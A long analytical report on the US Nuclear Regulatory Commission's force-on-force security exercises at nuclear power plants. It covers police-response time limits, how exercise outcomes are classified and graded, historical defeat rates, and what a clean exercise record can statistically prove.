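An insider can also help outsiders by telling them where the sensors are and how the guards will react. It takes judgment to decide how much of this knowledge an exercise should give the attackers, and in 2019 NRC staff were still evaluating how much to assume when they plan inspections and identify target sets.

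### The time to core damage

In Sandia's method, timing ends and the guards have lost once the attackers disable the last element of a target set. The core is still intact at that point. How long it stays intact depends on how fast the fuel heats up, regardless of how fast the attackers or guards move. In the invented plant with two pumps and two power supplies, the core would begin to melt 90 minutes after losing its cooling, while the attack in the example above lasts six minutes.

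Operators may use this interval if they can start the plant's backup pump within an hour of losing normal cooling. Responders who get control of the building after 40 minutes are far too late under the timeline method, but they leave the operators time to save the core.

The time to core damage also changes during an attack. If the operators shut the reactor down at the first alarm and the guards keep the cooling equipment running for eight hours, the fuel gives off much less heat by then. If the attackers destroy the pumps after that, the operators have longer to act than if the attackers had destroyed them in the first few minutes, so the delay is useful even if the defenders eventually lose.

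An analyst therefore also needs to estimate how long the attackers will be able to interfere with the operators, which the timeline method does not provide. That depends partly on who else is coming to help.

### How long must a plant hold out alone?

US plants have agreements with local police, but they do not count on police help in their plans for defeating the design basis threat. When the NRC revised its security rules in 2009, it wrote that a licensee's ability to defeat this threat did not depend on outside responders. NRC staff took this and similar remarks from 2007 to mean that a licensee must be able to defeat the threat with its own guards.

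In October 2018 the Commission, the presidential appointees who head the NRC, asked the staff how plants could get credit for help from the police and for more operator actions, including the use of FLEX equipment. FLEX equipment is the portable pumps and generators that US plants bought after the Fukushima accident. The staff answered in July 2020 with SECY-20-0070, which the NRC released in redacted form as *Technical Evaluation of the Security Bounding Time Concept* (2021).

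*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-20-0070* (2020), a written vote, describes two time limits that the staff proposed. The "reasonable assurance of protection time" is eight hours, during which a licensee should be able to defend its plant against the design basis threat on its own. The security bounding time is a shorter period that a licensee could justify for its site by showing how soon the police or its off-duty guards would arrive.

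Hanson supports the eight-hour limit by arguing that plants already have strong layers of protection, attackers grow weaker as an attack goes on, and more help should be available by then. These are good reasons to expect a plant to hold out for hours rather than days, but Hanson does not explain why the limit should be eight hours rather than six or ten.

Either limit would affect which equipment the guards have to protect. According to Hanson, the staff would compare the limit with the calculated time to core damage when considering how a plant's security program should cover the elements of its target sets. The detailed guidance is not public, but an invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that losing one group of equipment would damage the core after five hours. A plant that must hold out alone for eight hours has to defend that group with its own guards, because the damage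 would occur before the limit. If the licensee justified a bounding time of three hours, including the time its operators need to restore cooling, the core would survive the loss, and the guards might be able to concentrate on equipment whose loss would cause damage sooner.

The staff seem to have started using the eight-hour limit without waiting for a decision on police help. By September 2023 the NRC required its target set analysts to be able to define the protection time and explain how a licensee's target sets could account for it.

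### Three votes on police help

None of the three commissioners whose votes follow objected to counting the police, but they disagreed about whether doing so was a change of policy and how to make the change.

Kristine Svinicki, the chairman at the time, voted against reinterpreting the rules because she thought they already allowed plants to rely on outside responders. In *Chairman Svinicki Comments on SECY-20-0070* (2020), she argues that the staff had treated remarks from the Commission's replies to public comments as policy. She points out that the Commission had considered and rejected the idea that plant personnel must defend the site without additional responders. The 2009 rule requires licensees to document police assistance in their plans. In her view, the staff could proceed under their existing authority and should remove any contrary statements from their guidance.

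Hanson considered the change a significant departure from past practice and wanted the NRC to justify it in public and take comments. He also wanted each plant to apply for a license amendment before adopting a bounding time, so that the staff could review the police force's capabilities and the method for calculating the time to core damage.

David Wright partly agreed with Svinicki about the history, but he supported a formal interpretation because it would clarify the position. In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-20-0070* (2021), he proposed issuing it immediately and taking comments for 30 days afterwards. He would have let licensees use the ordinary process for changing a security plan, which requires NRC approval only if a change makes the plan less effective.

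Hanson had the better argument on procedure. A bounding time depends on predictions about the police and the reactor, and an error in either could leave a target set undefended. An outsider should therefore check a licensee's conclusion that its plan is no less effective.

### What the Commission decided

On June 6, 2024, almost four years after receiving the paper, the Commission approved the staff's recommendation to reinterpret the rules. The NRC published the proposed interpretation, *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs*, in January 2025. It defines the security bounding time as the time needed, from the start of an attack, to carry out a response plan with the police, stop the attackers from interfering, and complete any planned operator actions that prevent damage to the core or spent fuel. The proposal doesn't specify a number of hours, and each licensee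 would have to justify its own.

The proposed procedure is closer to Wright's position than to Hanson's. A licensee could adopt a bounding time without prior approval if it found that its security plan would be no less effective, and it would report the change to the NRC within two months. The NRC promised guidance on how to judge whether a plan would be less effective.

The NRC acknowledges that it has no authority over the police and that licensees cannot compel them to maintain the capabilities they have promised. Police officers also would not have to meet the training standards for plant guards. The agency relies on its confidence that the police will honor their commitments, and notes that its emergency planning rules already assume that local officials will do their best. It is reasonable to expect on this basis that the police will come, but a bounding time also requires estimates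 of when they will arrive and how long they will then take to clear the building. Licensees could measure at least the travel time in drills.

The comment period ended in March 2025. A year after the proposal, frtracker.app's *2 Federal Register documents in this docket* listed only one other document, a second notice from January 2025, so the NRC had apparently not finalized the interpretation.

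The NRC's proposed rule of June 2026 would go further by writing outside help into the regulation and letting some plants rely on it entirely. A conventional plant would find this hard to justify. If the police need 20 minutes to arrive, they cannot interrupt a six-minute attack, wherever the sensors are. They could only help by retaking the building before the core melts. In the invented plant, they would have to arrive, organize, and clear armed attackers out of an unfamiliar building within about an hour of the loss of cooling. A reactor that took two days to overheat would give them much more time.

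## When does an exercise count as effective, ineffective or indeterminate?

Once the mock battle ends, the inspectors have to decide what its result was. Under the procedure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put into effect in January 2026, they choose from three outcomes:

- An exercise is effective if the protective strategy protected the selected target set from "simulated destruction and compromise", so as to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage.
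- It is ineffective if the strategy failed to protect the set adequately and the attackers destroyed or compromised every element of it.
- It is indeterminate if something abnormal distorted the result so badly that the inspectors cannot determine the outcome, or if they cannot determine it reliably for some other reason.

Compromise presumably means disabling equipment without destroying it. The definitions of effective and ineffective also refer to the site's procedures, the regulations and other Commission requirements, so they cover more than whether a pump survived.

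Exercises in 2025 could have a fourth outcome, "marginal". According to the NRC's report on that year, this meant that the defenders prevented the loss of the complete target set but did not neutralize the attackers before they had simulated the loss of some of its elements.

### Neutralizing the attackers is a means

An exercise can be ineffective even if the guards kill every attacker. If a target set consists of two pumps and the attackers destroy both in the sixth minute, shooting the last attacker in the seventh does not change the result. The definitions also set no limit on the guards' losses, so a defense that loses most of its responders but saves one pump has protected the target set.

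Neutralization still matters, because attackers who remain alive and armed will usually keep trying to reach the remaining pump. In explaining why it inspects this area, the NRC says responders should be able to interdict and neutralize the attackers *to protect target sets* needed for safe shutdown. Under the 2025 definition of marginal, guards had to neutralize the attackers before the first element was lost to get a better result. The 2026 definition of effective doesn't mention neutralization.

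### How different endings would count

Suppose the inspectors have selected a target set of two pumps, A and B, and the plant has no backup. The table classifies five ways the exercise could end.

| How the exercise ends | 2025 categories | 2026 procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The guards stop the attackers before they reach either pump | Effective | Effective |
| The attackers destroy A, but the guards stop them before they reach B | Marginal | Effective |
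| The attackers destroy A and B, and the guards then kill them all | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| The guards save the pumps by a method foreign to their strategy or training | May be indeterminate | May be indeterminate |
| Controllers make mistakes that badly distort the fight | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

The two versions differ only when the attackers destroy one pump and the guards save the other. The 2026 version fits the definition of a target set better, because the plant can cool its core with either pump. The guards have therefore saved the core, though with no pump to spare. Outsiders could tell from the marginal label that the attackers had reached some of the equipment, but the label was crude because it was the same whether a target set lost one element out of five or four. Under the new procedure, someone who reads that an exercise was effective cannot tell whether the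 attackers reached any equipment.

A near miss can still lead to an inspection finding. Inspectors grade deficiencies in an effective exercise under the ordinary method for security findings, set out in the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026). Under that method, a newly discovered weakness that exposes some but not all elements of a target set has a low impact. A finding gives the licensee a reason to fix the problem, but low-impact findings always receive the lowest grade, so the grade doesn't distinguish a near miss from a minor lapse.

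### Winning the wrong way

An exercise can be indeterminate even when the guards defeat the attackers, because it tests the protective strategy, and a victory that owes little to the strategy is weak evidence for it. For example, a guard might park a fuel truck across the pump room door and delay the attackers until help arrives. This would be welcome in a real attack, but guards on another shift might not think of it. The guard might also have learned of the attackers' plan beforehand, since some of the licensee's staff receive it weeks before the exercise.

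The NRC's wording on this point has changed slightly. Its report on 2025 gives the example of guards who win with methods that the strategy did not anticipate or that conflict with their training. Under the 2026 procedure, it is enough that their training did not anticipate the methods. Read literally, this covers far more cases, because guards in any fight have to do some things that nobody taught them. However, the anomaly must also have significantly skewed the result, which inspectors judge case by case.

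In the NRC's example, the guards win. If they abandon their training and lose, the exercise presumably counts as ineffective, because they are there partly to demonstrate that they follow their training.

Inspectors also have to judge whether a controller's mistake changed the result. For example, a controller might let the attackers through a wall before they have had time to place the explosives to breach it, so they reach the pumps a minute early. If the responders arrived 30 seconds after the attackers destroyed the last pump, the mistake probably decided the result. If they arrived five minutes after the pump was destroyed, it probably didn't, and the inspectors could reasonably still call the exercise ineffective.

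### Cases that the public text leaves open

Effective and ineffective outcomes both depend on the *selected* target set. Suppose the inspectors select the two pumps, but the attackers change their plan and drain the spent fuel pool instead. The pumps survive, so the exercise does not meet the definition of ineffective. But the defenders have failed to prevent spent fuel sabotage, and preventing it is one of the purposes in the definition of effective. This should rarely happen, because the inspectors approve the attackers' plan beforehand. If it did, the inspectors would have to decide whether to follow the definition's wording or its purpose.

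The definitions also do not state how long the target set must survive. An exercise might end with a few attackers still inside the building, cut off from the last pump but not defeated. Under the 2025 categories, the exercise would probably have been rated marginal if they had already destroyed the other pump. Under the 2026 procedure it looks effective, but only if the inspectors are confident that the guards would have kept the attackers away from the last pump.

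Operator actions make the timing harder to judge. In the invented plant with a diesel-driven backup, the crew must begin starting the diesel pump within 60 minutes of losing normal cooling. Suppose the attackers destroy both ordinary pumps and occupy the diesel pump room. If the guards retake the room after 40 minutes, the crew still has time and the defenders have saved the last element. If the exercise stops after 20 minutes with the attackers still in the room, someone has to estimate whether the guards would have retaken it by the 60th minute. The NRC's detailed inspection procedure may settle such cases, but it is not public.

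### Two definitions of "ineffective"

The NRC has published two definitions of an ineffective exercise, and they are not equivalent. Under the 2026 procedure, an exercise is ineffective only if the attackers destroyed or compromised the whole selected target set. The definition in the NRC's report on 2025 does not refer to a target set. Under that definition, an exercise is ineffective if the licensee did not demonstrate effective implementation of its protective strategy in accordance with its approved plans, its procedures and the NRC's requirements.

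The difference matters if the guards save a pump but ignore their plan, for example by leaving their assigned positions to chase attackers across the site. Under the report's wording, the exercise could be rated ineffective because the licensee has not shown that it can carry out its approved strategy. The procedure's wording rules out that rating because the attackers did not complete the target set. The inspectors would then have to call the exercise effective with deficiencies, or indeterminate if the guards' behavior had skewed the result enough.

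Guards might also follow an approved plan exactly and lose both pumps because the plan was bad. The exercise would clearly be ineffective under the procedure. Under the report's definition, the licensee could argue that it implemented its strategy faithfully, although the NRC could reply that its regulations require the strategy to work.

The NRC probably meant the same thing by both definitions. The report defines a marginal exercise as one in which the defenders prevented the loss of a complete target set, which makes sense as a separate category only if losing a complete set is what makes an exercise ineffective. The NRC (2022) also tied the ineffective outcome to a failure to protect a complete target set in a technical explanation of its grading methods, and NRC staff repeated the procedure's definition to the Commission in early 2026. The procedure's definition is therefore a better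 guide to how inspectors classify an exercise than the report's, which is too loose to apply.

### What happens after each outcome

The NRC grades inspection findings by color. Green means very low significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. The NRC chooses the color using a significance determination process, and it has a separate one for force-on-force exercises.

NRC staff treat an ineffective exercise as a performance deficiency, the agency's term for a licensee's failure to meet a requirement or self-imposed standard when it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. Under the 2026 procedure, the finding is always Green. Inspectors must then review what the licensee has done to correct the problem, and the NRC must run another exercise.

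The NRC normally takes no further action on a Green finding once the licensee has corrected the deficiency. More serious findings can lead to supplemental inspections and other measures, up to an order to shut the plant down. An ineffective exercise is an unusual Green finding because the NRC tests the plant again.

After an indeterminate exercise, the follow-up depends on how much the inspectors managed to learn. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives these examples:

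| What the inspectors learned | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Nothing usable | The NRC runs another exercise |
| Something usable, but several guards performed poorly or controllers made significant mistakes | Inspectors observe an exercise that the licensee runs |
| Something usable, and the problems concerned individual guards or less serious controller mistakes | Inspectors review the licensee's corrective measures |

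An indeterminate outcome has no fixed color. If it involved a deficiency, the inspectors grade that deficiency under the ordinary method for security findings, as they do after an effective exercise, and the finding can be White or Yellow. In one of the NRC's examples, which it grades White, security officers worked for 60 days without completing all their required training, and this affected every response position on a shift. A plant could therefore pass its exercise and receive a White finding for such a failure, while a plant that lost its whole target set received a Green one. Inspectors at the second plant could presumably grade a training failure separately, but the loss of the target set would remain Green.

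### How the grading changed

The NRC issued the first version of its force-on-force grading procedure in July 2005. It added criteria for marginal performance and better tools for assessing failed exercises in July 2012, then revised the whole document in January 2014 to match changes in the exercise program. The current version, a complete rewrite from September 2025, is the first that the NRC did not mark for official use only. The agency wrote it for inspections with one NRC-led exercise instead of two, but in February 2026 the NRC staff asked the Commission to approve a new inspection procedure with two.

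Before the rewrite, inspectors gave each exercise points and added them up for the whole inspection. As the NRC explained in 2022, an ineffective exercise earned the most points, a marginal one fewer, an indeterminate one fewer still, and an effective one none. Inspectors reduced the total slightly if the plant's security program had no other significant weaknesses, or raised it slightly if it had some, and used the result to determine the color.

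The system capped findings at White for an inspection with one scheduled exercise and at Yellow for an inspection with two. Only a plant with other significant weaknesses could reach these caps, so a plant without such weaknesses could get nothing worse than Green for failing a single scheduled exercise.

A plant that had one ineffective exercise and no effective one in the same inspection had to undergo two more exercises run by the NRC. The inspectors used slightly higher point values for these and did not consider the strength of the rest of the security program. Two more ineffective exercises could lead to a Red finding.

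| Result | Points system | 2026 procedure |
|---|---|---|
| One scheduled exercise, ineffective, at a plant with no other significant weaknesses | Green | Green |
| One scheduled exercise, ineffective, at a plant with other significant weaknesses | White at most | Green |
| Two scheduled exercises, both ineffective, at a plant with other significant weaknesses | Yellow at most | Green |
| Two repeat exercises, both ineffective | Red at most | Green, unless NRC managers intervene |

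The change removed the risk that licensees would receive a higher grade, but its practical effect was smaller than it looks. All the ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to Green findings, so the NRC had not used the higher grades for years.

The idea of a flat grade also predates 2025. In an undated draft, written to carry out Commission instructions of October 2018, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already dropped the marginal outcome and made every ineffective exercise Green. The final version requires the NRC to run another exercise after every ineffective one, but the draft was more lenient. Inspectors would have considered another NRC-run exercise if the overall adequacy of the protective strategy was in doubt. If only part of the strategy was in doubt, they could have watched one of the licensee's own exercises. If individual guards had made mistakes, they could have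 just reviewed the licensee's corrections.

The NRC may soon replace the three outcomes. In April 2026 it decided to change how it characterizes exercises, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), and in June it issued a new exercise procedure that includes a scoring method. In July it revised the parent chapter on grading security findings, *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), which no longer describes the force-on-force method but still provides for appeals against force-on-force grades. The July *Table of Contents* (2026) for the NRC's inspection manual still lists the September 2025 version of the force-on-force method, so the definitions seem to have still been in force then.

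### Why is the loss of a whole target set "very low" significance?

The NRC does not appear to have published a reason for grading every ineffective exercise Green. An undated draft update of the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process*, which explains the grading methods, still describes the points system and the marginal outcome. The closest thing to a reason is the agency's 2022 explanation of why the points system had ceilings.

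Safety rules and simulated weapons make a mock attack artificial, and the NRC warned that a single exercise "may not be completely indicative" of how effective a plant's protection is. It also argued that one failure might reveal a weakness on only one of the attackers' possible routes. Failures in two scenarios with different routes and objectives are stronger evidence that the whole protective strategy is flawed.

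Chance is another reason for caution. The site in the earlier worked example would fail about 23 percent of its exercises but would fail two in a row only about 5 percent of the time, if the results were independent. One failure is therefore fairly weak evidence about such a site, while a second makes it much more likely that the site is worse than it seemed.

These are good reasons not to give a plant a Red finding after one poor exercise, but weaker reasons to give the same grade whatever happened in the exercise. An uncertain result can still be serious, and the points system accounted for the uncertainty by considering other exercises and the rest of the plant's security program.

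The Green rule also fits poorly with how the NRC grades other security findings. In its 2022 explanation of another grading tool, the agency noted that the probability of an attack is always unknown and the potential consequence is always core damage. Inspectors therefore graded a weakness by how much it would help an attacker. By that standard, losing a complete target set should matter a great deal, because the mock attackers got everything they needed.

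Under the current method for ordinary findings, the NRC can rate a weakness as more serious when inspectors find it in a plant's plans than when mock attackers exploit it in an exercise. Suppose that inspectors reading the plans find a roof hatch through which attackers could reach both pumps, and that the protective strategy could not stop them. The NRC rates the impact of such a weakness as high. The inspectors also rate how easily an attacker could discover and exploit it, from one to three, and average the ratings where several criteria apply. If the hatch has been there for two years and anyone with access to the site could notice it, it gets a three for duration and a two for visibility. The average of 2.5 rounds up to three, and the finding is Yellow. But if the mock attackers come through the same hatch and destroy both pumps, the exercise is ineffective and the resulting finding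 is Green.

Smaller failures can also receive a more serious grade than a lost exercise. In another NRC example, an officer fails to spot a firearm in a contractor's vehicle before it enters the protected area. The finding is White, even though plant staff escort the contractor and vehicle throughout.

A mock attack shows only that a particular team succeeded under artificial conditions, while a hatch with no defense behind it is a permanent feature of the plant. That difference could justify grading the hatch more severely than a defeat caused by poor shooting, but it would not justify a Green finding when the exercise exposes the hatch. Inspectors might grade the hatch as a separate finding, but the procedure does not make clear when a flaw in the strategy counts as separate from the exercise that exposed it. The procedure does let NRC managers look further into flaws that the grading method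 does not capture.

The compulsory repeat exercise makes up for some of this. It gives the licensee a reason to fix the problem and the NRC a chance to see whether the fix works, which a color alone would not. If the plant fails again, the inspectors may consider whether the licensee's corrections failed or a new problem appeared, and whether another exercise is needed. But the force-on-force method still provides only Green for an ineffective exercise, and anything more depends on the managers' discretion. A second failure after the licensee has had time to correct the first is much better evidence of a serious weakness, and the NRC should have kept a higher grade for it.

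## What have the exercises found, and how much do the results prove?

In the 1990s, mock attackers defeated between a third and a half of the US nuclear plants that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested. They now win about one exercise a year nationwide. Security has almost certainly improved, but the test has changed too, and each plant undergoes so few exercises that a clean record is weak evidence that the plant is secure.

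### The first ten years

The NRC ran its first program of mock attacks, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, from 1991 to 2001. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the program had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that 27 of those tested (47 percent) had failed to stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. In April 2002 testimony to Congress, quoted by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), program leader David Orrik said that 46 percent of the tests had exposed a significant weakness, meaning that the attackers had sabotaged a target set in simulation.

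The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a lower figure. For *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), GAO staff read the reports on all 80 evaluations. Their figures add up to 29 plants that lost at least one exercise, or 36 percent. If GAO and Lyman had counted the same thing, the attackers would have won in only two of the roughly 23 evaluations after 1998. Such a sudden improvement is possible, but GAO and Lyman more likely counted differently.

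Both figures probably make the plants look better defended than they normally were. The NRC notified plants up to 12 months before an exercise, and many used the time to hire guards, build barriers or train for it. Of the 45 plants that strengthened their defenses in such ways, 10 (22 percent) lost at least one exercise, compared with 19 of the 35 (54 percent) that defended themselves as their security plans specified.

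The comparison is rough because the reports often failed to mention extra guards. GAO found only 11 reports that mentioned them, but an NRC official said that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the plant's security plan required, by an average of 80 percent. If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations tested a normal number of guards, so at least seven of the 35 plants counted as normal also had extra guards. A plant could stop using the extra guards after the evaluation, and the NRC could not object because they had never been part of the plant's plan.

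The attackers were also weaker than the ones the plants had to be able to defeat. Plants assembled attacking teams that included some managers and had no training in terrorist tactics. Both sides generally carried rubber guns, and in one exercise the controllers could not tell when anyone had fired or whether a shot had hit. In every evaluation, the NRC also left out some of the capabilities the attackers were permitted to have. The official in charge told GAO that using them would have made the exercises too rigorous, and that the many resulting defeats might have ended the program.

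The NRC disputed the way critics used these results. In a letter to a member of Congress, Meserve (2003), then the agency's chairman, wrote that the evaluations "were not pass-fail exams" and were meant to find and correct weaknesses. He added that a weakness did not necessarily mean a credible attack would release radiation. This is true, since a containment building may hold even if the core melts. But Orrik's 46 percent counted only tests in which the attackers sabotaged a target set, not those with minor lapses.

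The NRC also complained that GAO's report lacked balance and overlooked the NRC's work since September 2001. GAO answered that the NRC had suspended its regular security inspections and its exercises, so only the old program was available to assess.

### Counting exercises and counting plants

The modern program has produced far fewer defeats. The NRC reports eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 (1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2 by year). In 2025 it ran 33 exercises, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal (the attackers got part of the target set) and two were ineffective. It cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because of the lapse in federal funding.

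The two defeats in 2025 were 6 percent of that year's exercises. Lyman counts plants instead, writing that "about five to ten percent of plants" still fail each year. He presumably means the plants that the NRC tests in a year, which are about a third of the total. In 2025 the NRC inspected 17 power plants, each with two scheduled exercises. Its report does not show whether both defeats happened at the same plant, so the share of inspected plants that failed was either 6 percent (one plant) or 12 percent (two plants). One defeat in a year with a similar number of inspected plants would also give about 6 percent, so Lyman's range roughly fits most years since 2018, but not 2020 or 2024, when no exercise was ineffective.

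The more exercises a plant undergoes, the more likely its defenders are to lose at least one. If they had a 6 percent chance of losing each exercise, independently, they would have a 12 percent chance of losing at least one of two and a 17 percent chance of losing at least one of three. The percentage of plants that lost at least one exercise therefore means little unless one knows how many exercises each plant had.

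POGO's *Championing Responsible National Security Policy* defends counting by plant, though it acknowledges that the 46 percent figure is controversial. It argues that even if a plant loses only one of four tests, the terrorists have still got in and caused a catastrophe. That is a good reason to take a single defeat seriously. But real attackers would probably get only one attempt, so the rate per exercise is a better guide to their chance of success. The rate per plant is a better guide to how many sites have a serious weakness somewhere.

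Published accounts do not always make clear whether they are counting exercises or inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #151* (2013) describes one defeat in at least 46 exercises at 23 plants in 2012, a failure rate of about 2 percent per exercise but 4 percent per plant. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* (2015) gives one failure in 23 exercises for 2014. The 23 may be inspections, and if each included two exercises, the failure rate per exercise was about 2 percent instead of 4.

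The yearly figures are too small to show a trend. If the true average stayed at one defeat a year, more than a third of years would have none and about a quarter would have two or more, so the rise from zero in 2024 to two in 2025 could easily be chance.

### How much did security improve?

Part of the fall since the 1990s could come from holding fewer exercises at each plant. Suppose that the early evaluations had four exercises each, as in POGO's example, and that 47 percent of plants lost at least one. If the results were independent, the chance of losing any single exercise would be about 15 percent. With the same guards and attackers but only two exercises, 27 percent of plants would lose at least one. That is a large drop with no improvement in security, but the recent figures are still far below 27 percent.

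Most other changes made the exercises harder for the defenders. From November 2000 the NRC stopped plants from adding guards, barriers or defensive positions for an exercise, though it completed only eight evaluations under that rule before suspending the program. In April 2003 it required plants to be able to defeat more attackers, with a longer list of weapons and equipment and a larger vehicle bomb. It also introduced trained attackers and laser weapons. The defenders have lost less often even though the test became harder, which is good evidence that they improved.

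GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) cites an industry estimate that US plants had spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements since September 2001. Owners of the plants that GAO's staff visited had hired guards, built bullet-resistant firing positions and surrounded the sites with concrete blocks or boulders weighing up to seven tons. Lyman, one of the program's sternest critics, agrees that plants perform significantly better than they did in the 1990s.

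The new attacker was still weaker than the one the NRC's own analysts had proposed, partly because the NRC considered what plants could manage. According to GAO, the commissioners judged that a private guard force could not reasonably defend against everything, so they removed two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use against a US plant. The analysts had already dropped some weapons after the industry objected, although the NRC attributed those changes to further analysis.

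Changes in scoring probably explain little of the fall. Orrik's definition of a significant weakness is close to today's definition of an ineffective exercise. In 2009 the NRC also made it harder for plants to count on operator actions, which would tend to make target sets smaller and easier for attackers to complete.

It is harder to rule out that practice has affected the results. After seven three-year cycles of inspections, licensees know a great deal about how the NRC plans its mock attacks, and some of what their guards have learned may help only in those exercises.

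### Advantages for the defenders

Even the shorter notice that plants get today helps them prepare. When GAO visited in 2004 and 2005, the NRC told plants the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and in 2012 it contacted them about six weeks ahead. Besides arranging a second guard force, the licensee can use this time to repair equipment, rehearse and make sure its guards are rested. The exercise therefore tests how well the plant can defend itself when it is prepared, which may be better than it would do on an ordinary night.

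The guards could often narrow down the time of the attack further. GAO watched three inspections and found that the NRC used the same schedule of night and day attacks each time. The attackers typically moved soon after the agreed period for the exercise began, though NRC officials said that the attack sometimes came later to keep the guards uncertain. Staff from other plants also observed the inspections and could learn these patterns before their own.

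Some guards may have learned the target as well. During a safety check before one exercise, a plant employee made gestures that may have pointed out the attackers' targets for that evening. In another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking up their starting positions inside the protected area, which could have revealed their route. The NRC later revised its procedures for the safety checks.

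The guards also know roughly how many attackers to expect, because the NRC tells licensees what threat they must be able to defeat. At one plant that GAO observed, some guards moved inside from their outdoor positions once they had accounted for that many attackers. This left nobody guarding a hole that the attackers had made in the perimeter. In a real attack, the guards could not know whether more attackers were coming.

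Exercises also remove a reason to hesitate, because guards firing lasers need not worry about whether the law allows them to shoot. During the 1990s evaluations, NRC officials questioned guards about when they could use deadly force. In 7 of the 80 cases, the officials found that guards did not understand or did not properly apply the agency's guidance. State laws on deadly force differed, and the officials feared that guards worried about their legal position might delay before shooting.

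### Advantages for the attackers, and errors that can help either side

The attackers have a large advantage because the inspectors study the protective strategy before planning the attack. Most of the regional inspectors interviewed for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009) called the inspections excessively adversarial, and a few believed that the scenarios exaggerated the real threat to plants. Of the headquarters staff who ran the exercises, those who gave an opinion thought them a fair test. The law supports the headquarters staff, since it requires the exercises to simulate the design basis threat as closely as is practicable, and that threat includes well-trained attackers with inside help.

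The auditors concluded that the program had adequate controls to keep its inspections thorough and in line with NRC standards. This is reassuring about how the NRC ran its exercises, but it does not show how closely the results would match a real attack. The auditors also found that most of the headquarters team had less than two years' experience with these inspections, although all the inspectors had served in the military or the police.

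Controllers can distort an exercise in favor of either side. The licensee selects and trains them. At one plant in GAO's study, they were staff volunteers with no background in security. The NRC concluded that their poor training was one reason the exercises there had no definite result. Faulty laser equipment also contributed.

Simulation distorts the results in other ways. The table's last column is a judgment based on how the exercises work, since nobody seems to have published measurements of these effects.

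| Artificial feature | How it can change the fight | Side it probably favors |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses for safety | The guards get time to work out where the attackers are | Defenders |
| Simulated explosives and barriers | The attackers wait for a set time instead of blasting or cutting their way in | Attackers if the time is too short, defenders if it is too long |
| Laser weapons | A bush or a thin door can stop a laser but not a bullet | Whoever is behind light cover |
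| Safety limits on running and climbing | The attackers cannot use some fast or unexpected routes | Defenders, unless their own responders have to slow down more |
| No danger of death | The guards do not have to overcome fear, while the assumed attackers are willing to die anyway | Defenders |

Together, these features probably favor the defenders, though it is impossible to say by how much. The NRC has reduced some of them. According to a page that tracks the agency's response to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC endorsed combat simulation software to make its tabletop drills more realistic and was working to use laser weapons more widely.

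### What two clean exercises prove

Suppose that a plant wins both exercises in an inspection. One way to measure what this proves is to ask how bad the plant's defense could be and still have a 5 percent chance of such a record. Statisticians call the answer the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of failure. If *p* is the chance of losing one exercise and the results are independent, the chance of winning *n* in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper bound is therefore the value of *p* for which:

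(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For one exercise, *p* is 0.95. For two, 1 − *p* is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22, so *p* is about 0.78. At this level of confidence, two clean exercises rule out only a defense that would lose more than 78 percent of the time.

| Exercises, all won | 95 percent upper bound on the chance of losing | Inspections needed, at two exercises each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | Half of one |
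| 2 | 78 percent | 1 |
| 4 | 53 percent | 2 |
| 10 | 26 percent | 5 |
| 59 | 5 percent | 30 |

At one inspection every three years, the 30 inspections in the last row would take 87 years, during which the plant's guards, equipment and assumed attackers would change many times.

The upper bound is the highest loss rate consistent with the record, not an estimate of how often the plant would lose. Anyone who knew about the plant's barriers, drills and inspections would guess a rate below 78 percent. But a mediocre defense can easily produce a clean record. The invented site in the earlier worked example, which loses 23 percent of the time, would win both exercises 59 percent of the time.

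Pooling the results of many plants gives a tighter bound. With two defeats in 33 exercises, the same method puts the upper bound for 2025 at about 18 percent. But pooling assumes that all the plants are equally good. An average failure rate of 6 percent could mean that every plant loses 6 percent of its exercises, or that one plant in eight loses half of its exercises and the others never lose. A weak plant would still win both of its exercises a quarter of the time, and its results would then look the same as a strong plant's.

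Running more exercises would not remove the bias caused by their artificial conditions. If advance notice makes every plant look better than it is, a hundred exercises with advance notice would give a precise estimate that still overstates how well the plants are defended.

### What a single exercise can reveal

Exercises are more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying that a plant is secure, because one exercise may be enough to reveal a way the defense can fail, while estimating how often it fails takes many. The undefended roof hatch in the earlier example is a problem whatever the plant's average success rate.

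The best public example is the plant where the guards left the hole in the perimeter uncovered. Attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises that GAO's staff watched there, and reached their targets in two. In those two, nobody could be sure whether the guards had stopped them first, so the NRC could not confirm that the protective strategy worked. An outsider who counted only definite defeats would probably have missed this plant, even though its exercises exposed problems with detecting and assessing intruders and with the guards' movements.

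The NRC required the licensee to install more security equipment immediately. The licensee told GAO that it spent another $37 million over the next six months. It raised firing positions that had been at ground level, demolished several buildings that attackers could hide behind, added cameras and put more guards inside the vital area. The NRC then tested the plant again and concluded that its defense was adequate. During the second inspection, the laser equipment also recorded several guards shooting at attackers who were out of range, a problem the plant could correct through training.

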